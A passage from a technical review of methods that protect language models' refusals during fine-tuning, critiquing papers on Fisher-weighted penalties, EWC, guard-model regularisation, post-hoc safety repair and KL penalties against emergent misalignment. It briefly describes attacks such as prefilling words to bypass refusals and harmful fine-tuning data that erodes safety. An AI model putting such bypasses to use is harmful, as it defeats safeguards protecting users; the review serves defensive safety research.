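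SafeAnchor removes directions that are perpendicular in the ordinary sense to what remains. Fisher-orthogonal projected natural gradient descent, a method from 2026, uses the Fisher matrix to decide what counts as perpendicular. Two changes $u$ and $v$ are then at right angles if

$$u^\top Fv=0$$

The difference can matter when weights interact. In the earlier matrix, with 5s on the diagonal and 4s off it, the direction to avoid might be a change in the first weight alone. An ordinary projection then leaves only changes in the second weight, and raising that weight by 1 has a Fisher penalty of 2.5. A Fisher projection also lowers the first weight by 0.8 for every 1 that it raises the second. The two effects partly cancel, which reduces the penalty to 0.9.

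If $u$ is an eigenvector of $F$ with eigenvalue $\mu$, though, $u^\top Fv$ equals $\mu\,u^\top v$, so the two kinds of right angle are the same. SafeAnchor blocks eigenvectors, so switching to the Fisher metric with the same matrix would change nothing. The switch could matter for methods that avoid individual safety gradients, which usually aren't eigenvectors.

### AlignGuard-LoRA and its Fisher matrix

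AlignGuard-LoRA penalises movement in the protected directions instead of blocking it. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, split LoRA's change to a weight matrix into two parts:

$$\Delta W=\underbrace{P\,\Delta W}_{\Delta W_A}+\underbrace{(I-P)\,\Delta W}_{\Delta W_T}$$

$P$ projects onto the leading eigenvectors of a Fisher matrix, $\Delta W_A$ is the part meant to affect alignment, and $\Delta W_T$ is the part left for the task. The training loss is

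$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda_A\lVert F^{1/2}\Delta W_A\rVert^2+\lambda_T\lVert M^{1/2}\Delta W_T\rVert^2+\text{overlap penalties}$$

The first penalty is like EWC's, but uses a low-rank version of the Fisher matrix instead of the diagonal. The second keeps the task part stable, using a matrix $M$ that sets how strongly to hold each direction. The overlap penalties discourage the two parts from changing the same weights or pointing in the same direction.

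The paper leaves unclear whether its Fisher matrix measures safety at all. The main text describes building the matrix from gradients of the task loss, and a later explanation says the estimate uses held-out examples that resemble the task. But an appendix says it uses "alignment-sensitive tokens". If the first description is right, the leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the task gradients are largest. Penalising changes along them would mostly slow down learning of the task, and would protect refusals only where refusals depend on the same directions.

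Das and colleagues did check for a connection with safety by moving the model along individual eigenvectors. Moving it along those with larger eigenvalues damaged refusals more. This supports the method whichever data they used, but it isn't conclusive, because a step in a direction that strongly affects the task loss may change the model's answers to everything, including harmful requests.

To measure the loss of safety, Das and colleagues collected 5,000 harmful one-line prompts and 5,000 harmless ones. The original model refused 91.3% of the harmful prompts. After fine-tuning on summarisation, it refused 71.4% with ordinary LoRA and 92.3% with AlignGuard-LoRA. On these figures, the method prevented all of the loss in refusals, but Das and colleagues describe the result as a 50% reduction in alignment drift, their term for the loss of safety behaviour.

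They also report that removing the Fisher penalty increased drift by about 17%. If this is a relative increase, most of the protection came from other parts of the method, but if it means 17 percentage points, nearly all of it came from the Fisher penalty. We can't tell which is meant from the refusal figures, because they show no loss under the complete method from which to calculate a relative increase.

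Another comparison adds the method's parts one at a time. Adding the Fisher penalty to ordinary LoRA lowered a measure of social bias from 0.40 to 0.38, and over-refusal from 0.11 to 0.10. The complete method lowered them to 0.33 and 0.08. But ordinary full fine-tuning, which Das and colleagues describe as damaging to alignment, did better still, at 0.30 and 0.07. These measures therefore don't seem to reflect the damage the method is supposed to prevent.

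The results for the overlap penalties cast more doubt on the experiments. One penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between $\Delta W_A$ and $\Delta W_T$. The two parts are perpendicular by construction, as the paper states, so this penalty is always zero and can't affect training. Yet Das and colleagues report that removing it increased drift by 11.4%. They also report that the angle between the two parts grows from about 35° to more than 70° during training, when it should be 90° throughout. Either the code doesn't follow the published formulas, or some of the reported numbers are wrong.

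All the safety tests use one model, described as "LLaMA 3 (7B)", though Meta's original Llama 3 models had 8 and 70 billion weights. I don't think the paper adds much evidence for or against Fisher penalties, but a low-rank penalty measured on safety prompts is still worth testing.

 

### Protecting the filters

Some of the filters around a main model are guard models, which are language models that classify requests as safe or unsafe. A company may fine-tune one for its own field. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of harmless data by fine-tuning three guard models on 2,000 Alpaca examples, with and without a penalty they call Fisher-Weighted Safety Subspace Regularization.

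The penalty acts on a model's hidden states instead of its weights. The researchers ran each original guard model on 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts and recorded its hidden state at the last token. In each of several layers, they then found 32 directions that capture the difference between the two groups and the variation within them. During fine-tuning, the penalty compares the new hidden state $h_\theta$ with the original $h_{\theta_0}$ along each direction $u_j$:

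$$\mathbb{E}_x\sum_j w_j^2\left[u_j^\top\big(h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\big)\right]^2,\qquad w_j\propto\mathbb{E}_x\left[\big(u_j^\top h_\theta(x)\big)^2\right]$$

Alssum and colleagues tested a version of Learning without Forgetting (LwF) that also compares hidden states, but it uses no safety prompts and treats all directions alike.

Those weights are not Fisher information. They measure how large the hidden state is along a direction, while Fisher information would measure how much the model's answer depends on it. Suppose the hidden state always has a value of 10 along one direction that the output ignores, and a value of 1 or −1 along another that decides whether the model calls a request unsafe. The weights are then in the ratio 100 to 1. Because the penalty squares them, it resists movement in the useless direction 10,000 times as strongly. A real Fisher weight would use the gradient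 of the log-probability with respect to the hidden state:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(u_j^\top\nabla_h\log p(y\mid x)\big)^2\right]$$

This would be zero for the useless direction, and the program could compute it with one backward pass per prompt.

Hossain and colleagues measured refusals on 20 harmful prompts by searching the answers for keywords:

| Guard model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
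|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| LlamaGuard, 8B | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 35% | 5% | 20% |

*Share of 20 harmful prompts refused; each prompt counts for five points.*

The Granite Guardian result may look dramatic only because the fine-tuned model broke. The measured distance between its average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts was exactly 0.00, and the similarity of those states to the original ones was also exactly 0.00. All of its answers were ambiguous, meaning that the model neither refused nor helped. One would expect these results if every hidden state had become zero, perhaps through a numerical fault. Repeating the run with different random seeds would show whether harmless data reliably cause the collapse. Until then, the 75% may mean only that the run with the penalty didn't break.

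The test also suits guard models poorly, because they classify requests and can do so correctly without using a refusal phrase. The original LlamaGuard "refused" only one of the 20 prompts, and ordinary fine-tuning appeared to improve it. Accuracy at separating harmful requests from harmless ones would be a much better measure.

WildGuard provides somewhat stronger evidence. Hossain and colleagues tested it on four sets of harmful prompts and used LlamaGuard to judge the answers. The attack success rate (ASR) was 9.2% for the original model, 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.6% with the penalty. These percentages are consistent with about 390 prompts, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. But the paper doesn't report how well the models learned from the new data. The penalty could have lowered the ASR by preventing most of that learning, although this wouldn't easily explain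 why the ASR fell below the original model's.

The abstract and introduction describe two new components, the weights and a penalty strength that adapts during training. The paper doesn't include the ablations promised in its introduction, which would isolate each component. The adaptation can't have done much. A run has about 190 weight updates, and the formula adjusts the strength by at most 2.5% every 20 steps. If a step means a weight update, the strength can rise by at most about a quarter over a run. An ordinary penalty on the same 32 directions, with equal weights and a fixed strength, might have worked just as well.

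### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

A company may discover the loss of refusals only after fine-tuning. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) propose a repair for that situation in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*. (Bach and others tested EWC in a later paper.) The repair swaps the roles that safety and the new task have in EWC. It uses curvature to protect the new task and harmful examples to decide how to change the weights.

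The method needs a set of task examples to retain and a set of harmful examples to forget. It looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ that makes the harmful text less probable without raising the task loss much. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the harmful examples and $H$ is the curvature of the task loss, the idealised problem is

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\;g^\top\Delta\theta\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta\le\delta^2$$

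where $\delta$ limits the harm to the task. The solution points along $H^{-1}g$, so it takes large steps where the task loss is flat and small steps where it is steep.

Suppose the task curvature is 9 for one weight and 1 for another, and the gradient of the loss on harmful text is 1 for both. The method changes the first weight by 0.11 and the second by 1, which raises the loss on harmful text by about 1.11 and the task loss by 0.56. A plain gradient step changes both weights equally, so to raise the loss on harmful text by the same amount, it would change each by 0.56 and raise the task loss by 1.54.

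Bach and colleagues estimate $H^{-1}$ with L-BFGS, an algorithm that infers curvature from how the gradient changes between nearby points. They also mix in some curvature from the harmful examples. $H$ is not a Fisher matrix either, but it should be close to the Fisher matrix for the task if the model predicts its task data well, so the method is at least related to the others.

They fine-tuned three models on Dolly and tested them on 382 harmful prompts:

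| Model | Original | After LoRA | After repair | Dolly loss, LoRA | Dolly loss, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 24.7% | 1.5% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% | 1.1 | 1.3 |

*Share of unsafe answers and loss on the fine-tuning task; lower is better for both.*

The repair removed nearly all the unsafe answers, along with a small part of what the models had learned. It worked less well when the researchers started the model's answer with four words or word pieces chosen to bypass a refusal. Under that attack, the ASR for Llama-3.1 was 47.4% originally, 78.4% after LoRA and 63.0% after repair, so about half of the increase from LoRA remained.

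Bach and colleagues argue that the repair is possible because fine-tuning leaves the model's safety structure intact. They compared the losses of the original and fine-tuned models on 330 harmful instructions and found correlations between 0.77 and 0.995, with much lower correlations on ordinary instructions. But a high correlation shows only that the same texts remain relatively likely or unlikely after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's rate of unsafe answers from 0% to 21.4%, even though its correlation was 0.992. The repair's success is better evidence that refusals can be recovered.

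The repair may partly work by undoing the fine-tuning. Qwen's score on GSM8K maths problems was 76.4% originally, 60.2% after LoRA and 75.1% after repair. Its truthfulness score also returned most of the way to the original, while its loss on Dolly rose. Kim and colleagues found that blending fine-tuned weights with the original ones reduces the ASR too. A fair test would therefore be to blend the two sets of weights until the loss on Dolly matched the repaired model's, then compare the two models' refusals. If the blended model did equally well, the harmful examples and the curvature would be unnecessary.

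The main results also leave out over-refusal. The method pushes the model away from harmful text, so it could make the model refuse harmless questions that look similar.

### Separating Fisher weights from everything else

These methods share a vocabulary more than a measurement:

| Method | What it measures | Safety examples | Reported cost | Comparison with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
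| SafeAnchor | Empirical Fisher of safety answers | 500, plus 200 test prompts | About 12 minutes per round and 18% longer steps | None in the ablation |
| AlignGuard-LoRA | Empirical Fisher, probably of the task | Unclear | Less than 15% more training time | Only for the task part |
| Guard-model penalty | Size of hidden states | 80 prompts, some repeated | Runs the original model during training | None |
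| Repair after fine-tuning | Curvature of the task loss | A set of harmful examples | Separate repair after training | None in the main results |

Das and colleagues come closest to making the missing comparison, although their weights apply to the task part of the update. With equal weights in $M$, drift was 13.2% and the average score on a set of language tasks was 85.1. Weights based on squared gradients gave 9.1% and 85.7, and Fisher weights gave 7.4% and 86.3. If the figures are reliable, some kind of unequal weighting helps. But the average squared gradient is itself a diagonal empirical Fisher, so the difference between the last two results may come from how the researchers scaled the values. They also don't report matching the overall strength of the three penalties, so a difference in strength could explain the advantage over equal weights.

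SafeAnchor would be the best setup for running the comparison properly. A researcher could keep its eight directions per matrix and replace the projection with two penalties, one weighted by the eigenvalues and one with equal weights. After tuning both to give the same task score, any remaining difference in refusals would come from the Fisher weights. A third run could replay the same 500 examples without a Fisher matrix. Alssum and colleagues' results suggest that replay would be hard to beat, since replaying 250 stored examples kept the ASR below 1% after harmless maths training.

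## Does a Fisher matrix measured before fine-tuning stay accurate during it?

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) computes the Fisher matrix once, before fine-tuning, and uses it until training ends. Most related methods also measure the model only once, usually to save computing time. Hossain and colleagues, for example, never update the directions that their guard-model penalty protects. *GradShield* (2026) identifies harmful examples in fine-tuning data by checking whether training on each one would lower a safety score. In theory, the check should be run on every version of the model that training passes through, but *GradShield* uses only the initial model and a single safety example, and reports that this works well in practice.

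In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer and colleagues argue that fixed protection of this kind is bound to fail. Their mathematics describes a plausible way for fine-tuning to reach safety-sensitive directions that it avoided at first, but it doesn't rule out a fixed penalty stopping this. In the two experiments that compare measuring once with measuring repeatedly, a single measurement gave most of the benefit.

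### Why a small subspace should be hard to hit

Springer and colleagues start by calculating that a random step should do almost no damage when only a few Fisher eigenvalues are large. If refusals depended on 100 directions in a model with seven billion weights, then on average about one part in 70 million of the step's squared length would lie in those directions.

Real fine-tuning does far more damage than this calculation predicts. Springer and colleagues point out that the damage also varies between datasets in ways that the datasets' similarity to safety data doesn't explain. They conclude that the calculation wrongly assumes that fine-tuning steps are random and that the Fisher matrix stays the same as the weights move.

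If the new task's gradient already has a large component in the sensitive subspace, refusals will weaken from the first step, even if the Fisher matrix never changes. This alone could explain the weaker refusals. Springer and colleagues acknowledge this case but set it aside as the simpler one. It may also be the more common case, since blocking just eight directions per matrix in SafeAnchor noticeably slowed the learning of new tasks.

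### How the path can bend

Their main result concerns a task whose gradient avoids the sensitive subspace at the start. It rests on three conditions, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

- A few eigenvalues of the safety Fisher matrix $F$ are large, and the rest add up to almost nothing.
- The initial task gradient $g$ has almost no component in the sensitive subspace, so $Pg\approx0$, where $P$ projects onto that subspace.
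- The curvature of the task loss turns the path towards the subspace. If $H_{\text{task}}$ is the Hessian of the task loss, then $\lVert F^{1/2}PH_{\text{task}}\,g\rVert\ge\gamma$ for some positive number $\gamma$.

A simple example illustrates the third condition. Suppose increasing the weight $x$ makes a model more willing to answer and increasing the weight $y$ makes it better at maths, with both at 0 after safety training. Let the task loss be $-y(1+x)$. At first, changing $x$ alone doesn't affect the loss, because the model is still bad at maths, so the gradient points entirely along $y$. Once $y$ has grown, raising $x$ also lowers the loss. Training then starts to change the weight that controls refusals, even though the initial gradient with respect to that weight was zero.

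The general derivation treats training as gradient flow, a continuous version of very small steps, in which time $t$ is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The weights move at a velocity of $-g$. Differentiating once more gives their acceleration, $H_{\text{task}}\,g$, so for short times

$$\theta(t)-\theta_0\approx-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}H_{\text{task}}\,g$$

Projecting onto the sensitive subspace removes the first term, because $Pg\approx0$. What remains grows as $t^2$. The safety cost is half the squared Fisher length of that movement:

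$$\tfrac12\left\lVert F^{1/2}P(\theta(t)-\theta_0)\right\rVert^2\gtrsim\tfrac12\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\gamma^2t^4}{8}$$

In the two-weight example, after training for time $t$, $y$ is about $t$ and $x$ is about $t^2/2$. If the Fisher entry for $x$ is 1, the damage is 0.0002 at $t=0.2$ and 0.0033 at $t=0.4$. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 16, which could look like a sudden collapse after a safe start.

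### A gap in the proof

The fourth-power law is plausible, but the published proof doesn't establish it. The Fisher formula for the safety loss is an approximation, and its error can be as large as the cube of the distance the weights have moved. That distance is proportional to $t$, mostly in flat directions, so the error can be of order $t^3$. The proof needs $t$ to be small, and for small $t$ an error of order $t^3$ is larger than the $t^4$ effect.

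The two-weight example shows how the guarantee can fail. Suppose the log-odds of refusing are $s_0-x+y^2/2$. The only nonzero entry in the starting Fisher matrix is the one for $x$, because the slope of $y^2/2$ is zero at $y=0$. All three conditions hold, and training moves $x$ by about $t^2/2$ as before. But $y^2/2$ is also about $t^2/2$, so the two terms nearly cancel, and the safety loss grows only as $t^8$.

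I chose this case so that the extra effect cancels the drift, which is unlikely to happen in real models. Normally the extra effect would add to the drift or remove only part of it, and the damage would still grow as $t^4$. The conditions therefore make damage likely but not inevitable.

The proof also gives less evidence that a Fisher matrix becomes outdated than the paper's argument suggests. The main theorem keeps the sensitive subspace fixed and shows the path bending into it. An appendix lets the subspace rotate, using a standard bound that makes the rotation at most proportional to the distance moved. The rotation then subtracts $\rho t^2$ from the predicted drift, for some constant $\rho$. The paper requires $\gamma>\rho$ for the result to hold, although its own inequality needs $\gamma>2\rho$. So the theorem covers only cases where the subspace turns slowly compared with the path,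 and it doesn't show that a measurement goes out of date.

In a later abstract, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), including Springer, are more cautious and write that fixed protection "can fail" under gradient descent. (The abstract is listed under the title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, which seems to belong to a different paper.) But they still describe the three conditions as sufficient to guarantee degradation, which isn't true of the conditions as first published.

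### What protection does to the drift

The theorem describes training without any protection. Springer and colleagues apply its conclusion to methods that project gradients away from the sensitive subspace, which they say protect only temporarily unless the projection tracks the subspace as it changes. But if a method removes every gradient's component along the original sensitive directions, ordinary gradient descent never moves the weights along them, whatever the curvature of the task loss. The protection can then fail only if other directions become sensitive, which may well happen but isn't shown by the theorem.

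A penalty such as EWC allows some movement. Its effect is easiest to see in a toy model with one sensitive weight $x$, on which the task pushes harder as training goes on:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=t-kx,\qquad x(0)=0$$

Here $k$ is the penalty strength multiplied by the measured curvature. If the true curvature is 1, the results at $t=4$ are:

| Penalty $k$ | Distance moved | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 32 |
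| 1 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.08 |

*A toy model; lower is safer.*

The penalty's pull starts at zero, so under EWC the drift $x$ still begins as $t^2/2$, and the safety loss briefly grows as $t^4$. Later, $x$ grows roughly as $t/k$, and the safety loss grows as $t^2$. The penalty slows the drift but can't stop it while the push keeps growing.

In practice the push should fade as the model learns the task. If it stopped at $t=4$, the weight with $k=1$ would return from 3.0 to 0.4 by $t=6$, while the unprotected weight would stay at 8.0. A model that finishes learning its task during a long run could therefore end with less damage than it had halfway through.

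The toy model also shows why an outdated measurement would matter. Suppose the curvature has risen tenfold since the developer measured it, so $k$ is 1 when it should be 10. The weight then moves almost eight times as far as it would with the correct $k$. A tenfold rise may be realistic, since Guo and colleagues measured an 11.2-fold rise in last-layer safety curvature, though some rise was to be expected once the model had stopped refusing.

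### Testing the theory with the Overlap Score

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They first estimated Fisher matrices from 100 safe answers in the BeaverTails dataset and found that a few eigenvalues dominated. Using only 100 answers limits the rank in advance, so comparing the spectrum with one from other data is more useful. Guo, Wu and Yiu made this comparison for SafeAnchor and found that a random subset of training data gave a nearly flat spectrum, while the safety examples did not. That supports the first condition, though the repeated wording of refusals could account for some of the difference.

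They next fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate their answers to the AdvBench prompts from 1 to 5:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SAMSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
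| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

*Average harm scores in Springer and colleagues' experiments; lower is safer.*

Alpaca Top 100 consists of harmless examples that earlier researchers selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful examples. The paper says all fine-tuning increased harm, but two of the Llama runs with LoRA scored slightly lower on harm than the original model.

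To predict these scores, the researchers calculated how far each finished update extends into the sensitive directions. For a weight change $\Delta W$ in one matrix, the Overlap Score is

$$\text{OS}=(R\,\Delta w)^\top F\,(R\,\Delta w)$$

where $\Delta w$ is $\Delta W$ written as one long list, $R$ is a random projection that compresses the list to 4,096 numbers, and $F$ is the Fisher matrix of gradients compressed in the same way. Apart from the compression and a factor of one half, this is the safety cost that EWC approximates with a diagonal.

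Under full training, the score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones. It missed Alpaca Top 100, whose overlap was close to that of the harmless data. The researchers attribute this to noise from the projection or to the variety of Alpaca's questions. The score also seems to have missed GSM8K. The researchers describe the overlap of harmless datasets as substantially lower, yet the Qwen model trained on GSM8K scored 3.42 for harm, close to the 3.68 for Alpaca Top 100.

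With LoRA, the score showed no clear relationship with harm. Springer and colleagues suggest either that LoRA changes the leading directions of the weights, which makes a Fisher matrix measured before training less relevant, or that predicting harm under LoRA requires the curvature term. Either explanation would support their theory, but nobody has tested them.

The random projection could be a bigger problem than the paper acknowledges, because it measures small overlaps unreliably. With a projection to 4,096 numbers, the error is larger than the overlap itself once the cosine similarity between a safety gradient and the update is below 1/64. The Overlap Score then mostly measures how far the weights moved in any direction, which may be further for harmful data. Comparing the score with the size of each update would show whether the Fisher matrix adds any information, but the paper reports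 no such comparison.

If the full-training result does reflect safety directions, it counts against the paper's argument. The score uses a Fisher matrix measured before fine-tuning to evaluate an update at the end of fine-tuning, so the score works only if the old matrix still contains useful information by then.

Neither the experiments nor the appendices test the new part of the theory. They contain no measurement of the coupling $\gamma$, and no record of safety loss over time that could be compared with $t^4$. Springer and colleagues say that computing the curvature term is too expensive. That is true of the full matrix $H_{\text{task}}$, but $\gamma$ requires only its product with the gradient, which two gradients are enough to estimate:

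$$H_{\text{task}}\,g\approx\frac{g(\theta_0+\epsilon g)-g(\theta_0)}{\epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small number. The average squared dot product of this vector with the safety gradients estimates $\gamma^2$, and it takes little more computation than computing the Fisher matrix.

A researcher could also easily test the growth rate by saving the model after each early step and measuring its KL divergence from the reference model on safety prompts. Doubling the training time should multiply the divergence by 4 if the task overlaps with safety from the start, and by 16 if the divergence comes from curvature. The result might match neither, because small batches add random movement in the sensitive directions from the first step, and optimisers such as AdamW change the direction of each step.

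The safety scores that Guo, Wu and Yiu recorded with ordinary LoRA give a rough picture of safety loss over a longer period. Llama-2-7B-Chat lost 13.1 points in the first round of fine-tuning, 16.8 in the second and 17.9 in the third. The loss speeds up slightly, but much less than a fourth-power law would predict. This doesn't refute the theory, because the rounds used different subjects and were probably too long for a law about the onset of damage, but it suggests that the theory can't be used to forecast how much safety a model will lose over a whole training run.

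### How quickly do safety directions change?

*ASCENT* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct measurement. (This is a different Qi from the one who led the 2023 fine-tuning experiments.) It covers four models with 7 to 30 billion weights, and the largest is bigger than the models in most work on this subject.

ASCENT uses the gradient of a safety score instead of a Fisher matrix. The fine-tuned model answers harmful requests, Llama-Guard-3-8B rates the answers, and ASCENT backpropagates the rating to the model's weights. For each weight matrix, it keeps the few strongest components of the gradient. It first uses these to nudge the model towards safer answers, a step called calibration. During the task training that follows, it shrinks the parts of each update that would lower the safety score and leaves the rest unchanged.

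To find out how long the components stay useful, the researchers measured them again after $k$ training steps and calculated the cosine similarity between old and new:

$$R(k)=\frac{\langle G_0,G_k\rangle}{\lVert G_0\rVert\,\lVert G_k\rVert}$$

$G_0$ contains the original components and $G_k$ the new ones. The similarity fell gradually but stayed above 0.8 for 16 steps in all 16 combinations of model and task. A similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, a large change for 16 steps, given that a fine-tuning run may have thousands.

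A Fisher matrix could change much more slowly than gradient similarity does. For example, the safety loss $\tfrac12(9x^2+y^2)$ has the same curvature everywhere, but its gradient points along $x$ at $(0.1,0)$ and along $y$ at $(0,0.1)$, so the similarity between the two gradients is zero. Sampling error may also account for some of the drop in similarity, and measuring an unchanged model twice would show how much.

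ASCENT's results did get worse when the researchers measured less often:

| Task | Every 4 steps | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 8.3% | 8.9% | 9.8% | 11.1% | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| News sorting | 3.9% | 4.2% | 4.8% | 5.4% | 7.2% | 9.0% |
| Maths | 5.3% | 5.8% | 6.4% | 7.3% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| Science questions | 4.3% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 6.0% | 8.1% | 10.4% |

*Attack success rate (ASR) on JailbreakBench, averaged over four models in Qi and colleagues' experiments; lower is safer.*

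This result doesn't isolate the effect of outdated information, because each new measurement comes with a calibration step that also makes the model safer. A model measured every 4 steps gets six times as many calibration steps as one measured every 24. Measuring less often also let the model learn more, with maths accuracy rising from 90.2% when measuring every 4 steps to 92.0% when measuring every 16. An experiment could isolate the effect of outdated information by calibrating equally often in two runs and updating the Fisher matrix in only one.

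Another of their experiments compared measuring the gradient once with measuring it repeatedly. Averaged over two models and four tasks, the ASR was 32.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, 12.0% when ASCENT measured the gradient once, and 7.8% when it measured repeatedly. With one measurement, ASCENT therefore achieved about five-sixths of the improvement from repeated measurement. Much of that came from the initial calibration, which is extra safety training. But reusing the old measurement to filter later updates lowered the ASR by another 6.8 points, so the measurement must have stayed at least somewhat useful.

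SafeAnchor's results are similar. After each round, the method recomputes the Fisher matrix on the fine-tuned model and merges the new leading directions with the old ones. The final safety score was 85.2 with these updates and 80.1 without them, compared with 43.6 for ordinary LoRA. Even the 5-point gain may not all come from tracking changes in the model, because the first measurement covers only one of LoRA's two factors and later measurements may just be adding the other.

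Bach and colleagues claim that safety structure survives fine-tuning, but they compared losses on harmful texts, not sensitive directions in weight space. Their result therefore doesn't settle whether a Fisher matrix measured beforehand stays accurate. They also conclude that safety behaviour shifts to less influential parts of weight space, which, if true, would be a reason to measure the matrix again.

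### Measuring again during training

A round of SafeAnchor's training takes about 940 steps if each step uses 16 examples. Repeating its 12-minute Fisher calculation every 16 steps would add around 12 hours per round, while the whole three-round experiment took less than 8. Using only 100 safety examples for each calculation, which reduced SafeAnchor's safety only slightly, would shorten the added time to a little over 2 hours per round.

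Remeasuring the Fisher matrix after a fixed number of steps is probably the wrong schedule. The rotation bound depends on how far the weights have moved, so a run with a high learning rate needs new measurements sooner. A program could instead occasionally compute the KL divergence on a few safety prompts, compare it with the Fisher formula's prediction, and remeasure the matrix when the gap grows.

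A program that remeasures the Fisher values during fine-tuning also has to keep EWC's anchor, the weights the penalty pulls toward, fixed. If it moves the anchor with each update, the penalty stops opposing the drift that has already occurred. Suppose a task pushes on a weight with a constant force of 1 against a spring of stiffness 10. The weight settles 0.1 from its starting point. If the program moves the anchor to the weight's current position each time it settles, the weight is 1.0 from its starting point after settling ten times, even though the stiffness stayed at 10.

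SafeAnchor may have a mild form of this problem. Its KL penalty compares the model with the previous round's model, which has already lost some safety. The safety score fell by about 2 points per round over five rounds, without levelling off. The refusal test after each round avoids this weakness because it compares the model's refusal rate with the original model's. But it triggered extra safety training after only 3 of 15 rounds, so a slow decline mostly went uncorrected.

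Measuring a model that has drifted also changes which answers are best to use. In the one-weight model of refusal, the two kinds of Fisher information behave very differently as refusals disappear:

| Probability of refusing | Using the model's own answers | Using written refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.98 |

Before fine-tuning, the model's own answers give a better measurement of Fisher information than written refusals do. But once the model complies with confidence, its own answers give a small value again, so the penalty that should pull it back becomes weak. Written refusals give a large value at that point. They no longer measure the curvature of the KL divergence, but they would make the penalty stronger as safety gets worse.

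All of this requires safety prompts during fine-tuning, so the developer loses one of EWC's few practical advantages, which is that it can work from stored Fisher values alone. A developer who has the prompts can also store the reference model's token probabilities for them and penalise the KL divergence directly. This measure stays accurate however far the weights move and doesn't require a Fisher matrix.

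## How do methods without Fisher weights compare?

A Fisher penalty needs safety examples, extra memory and a penalty strength that is hard to choose. Simpler methods protect refusals by limiting changes to other things, such as the model's answers, its hidden states or certain directions in its weights. The reported attack success rates (ASRs) for several of these methods are much lower than those elastic weight consolidation (EWC) reached in most tests, though some methods lower the ASR partly by preventing the model from learning its new task.

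### Penalising changes in the answers

The Fisher formula approximates the KL divergence, so a developer who has safety prompts can penalise the KL divergence itself:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{safety}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

With the same $\lambda$, EWC's penalty approximates this KL term for small weight changes, ignoring interactions between weights. The two penalties can differ a lot after larger changes.

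In the one-weight model, the weight $s$ is the log-odds of refusing and starts at 4.6 (99% refusal). If $p$ is the current probability of refusing, the KL penalty pulls $s$ back with a force of $\lambda(0.99-p)$, while EWC pulls with $\lambda\times0.0099\times(4.6-s)$. The two forces are nearly equal at first, but when refusal has fallen to 50%, the KL pull is 11 times as strong. If poisoned data reward compliance with the same requests, they push $s$ down with a force of $p$. At $\lambda=9$, training then stops at 89% refusal with the KL penalty and at 43% with EWC, which would need a $\lambda$ of 36 to stop at 89%.

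The direct penalty takes more computation, because every training step runs the current model on safety prompts as well as on the task. With LoRA, the developer doesn't have to store the reference model's probabilities, because they can be recomputed by switching the adapter off. Dark Experience Replay closely resembles this penalty, and it protected refusals far better than EWC in Alssum and colleagues' tests.

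Many KL penalties, however, compare the two models on the fine-tuning data instead of on safety prompts. For small changes, this is roughly a Fisher penalty measured on the new task, so it mainly penalizes the changes the developer wants.

### KL penalties against emergent misalignment

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested a KL penalty of this kind in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned models on four narrow datasets of bad code or bad legal, medical and security advice, then looked for misaligned answers to general questions. The penalty suppressed the broad misalignment and kept the answers coherent. But it also stopped the models from learning the narrow behaviour, and it hindered learning on a harmless arithmetic task that required answers unlike the model's usual ones.

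These results probably have the same cause. The penalty compares answers on the examples that teach the bad behaviour, so it can prevent broad misalignment by stopping the model from learning those examples at all. Kaczér and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding that the misalignment spreads after only a little training without the penalty, so a later fine-tuning run could undo the protection.

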